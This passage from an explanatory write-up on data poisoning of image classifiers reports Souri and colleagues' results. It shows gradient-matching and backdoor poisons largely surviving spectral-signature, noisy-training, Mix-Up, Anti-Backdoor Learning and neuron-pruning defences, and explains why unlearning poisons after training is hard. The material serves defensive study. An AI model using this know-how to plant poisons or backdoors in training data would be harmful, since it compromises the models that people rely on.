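| None | 70% | 92.16% |
| Spectral signatures | 50% | 90.24% |
| Noisy training | 50% | 91.34% |
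| Mix-Up | 40% | 91.39% |

The attack still had a substantial chance of success against all three defences. The round percentages suggest ten victims per defence, so the defences differ by only two or three victims, which could easily be due to chance.

Souri and colleagues also chose settings that kept accuracy high. They acknowledge that stronger settings could suppress the attack but reduce accuracy further, as noisy training did against ordinary gradient matching. The experiment therefore shows that these defences give little protection when they lower accuracy by only one or two points, but not that generated poisons defeat them at every setting. It also leaves out EPIC and simulated poisons, the two defences with the best results from that period.

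### Removing the effect afterwards

A victim who discovers the attack after training can delete the poisons and train again from scratch. This removes their influence completely only if the victim finds them all. It also requires another full training run, so researchers have looked for ways to make a trained network unlearn particular images without retraining.

Reversing the poisons' updates doesn't work well against gradient matching. The poisons changed the network's output on the target through thousands of small steps, each computed at different weights, and the victim normally has only the final weights. At those weights, the poisons' gradients are small and may no longer point in the direction that caused this change. The poisons are also recognisable images of their class, so unlearning them may damage what the network correctly learned about that class as well as remove the planned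 error.

Souri and colleagues tested two repair methods against the backdoor version of their attack, again with 50 poisons. Anti-Backdoor Learning treats the training images with the smallest losses as suspected poisons and makes the network unlearn them. Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes neurons that are especially sensitive to changes in the weights.

| Method | Backdoor success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
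| None | 47.71% | 92.15% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 27.56% | 89.95% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 29.89% | 82.52% |

Both methods reduced the backdoor's success by less than half, and pruning also lowered accuracy by almost ten points. They are designed for backdoors, where many test images share a trigger and may rely on the same neurons. When the target is a single unaltered image, there is no such pattern to detect, and the model's owner may not know which image to test. The vulnerability measures of Xu and colleagues could narrow the search if the important images are known in advance.
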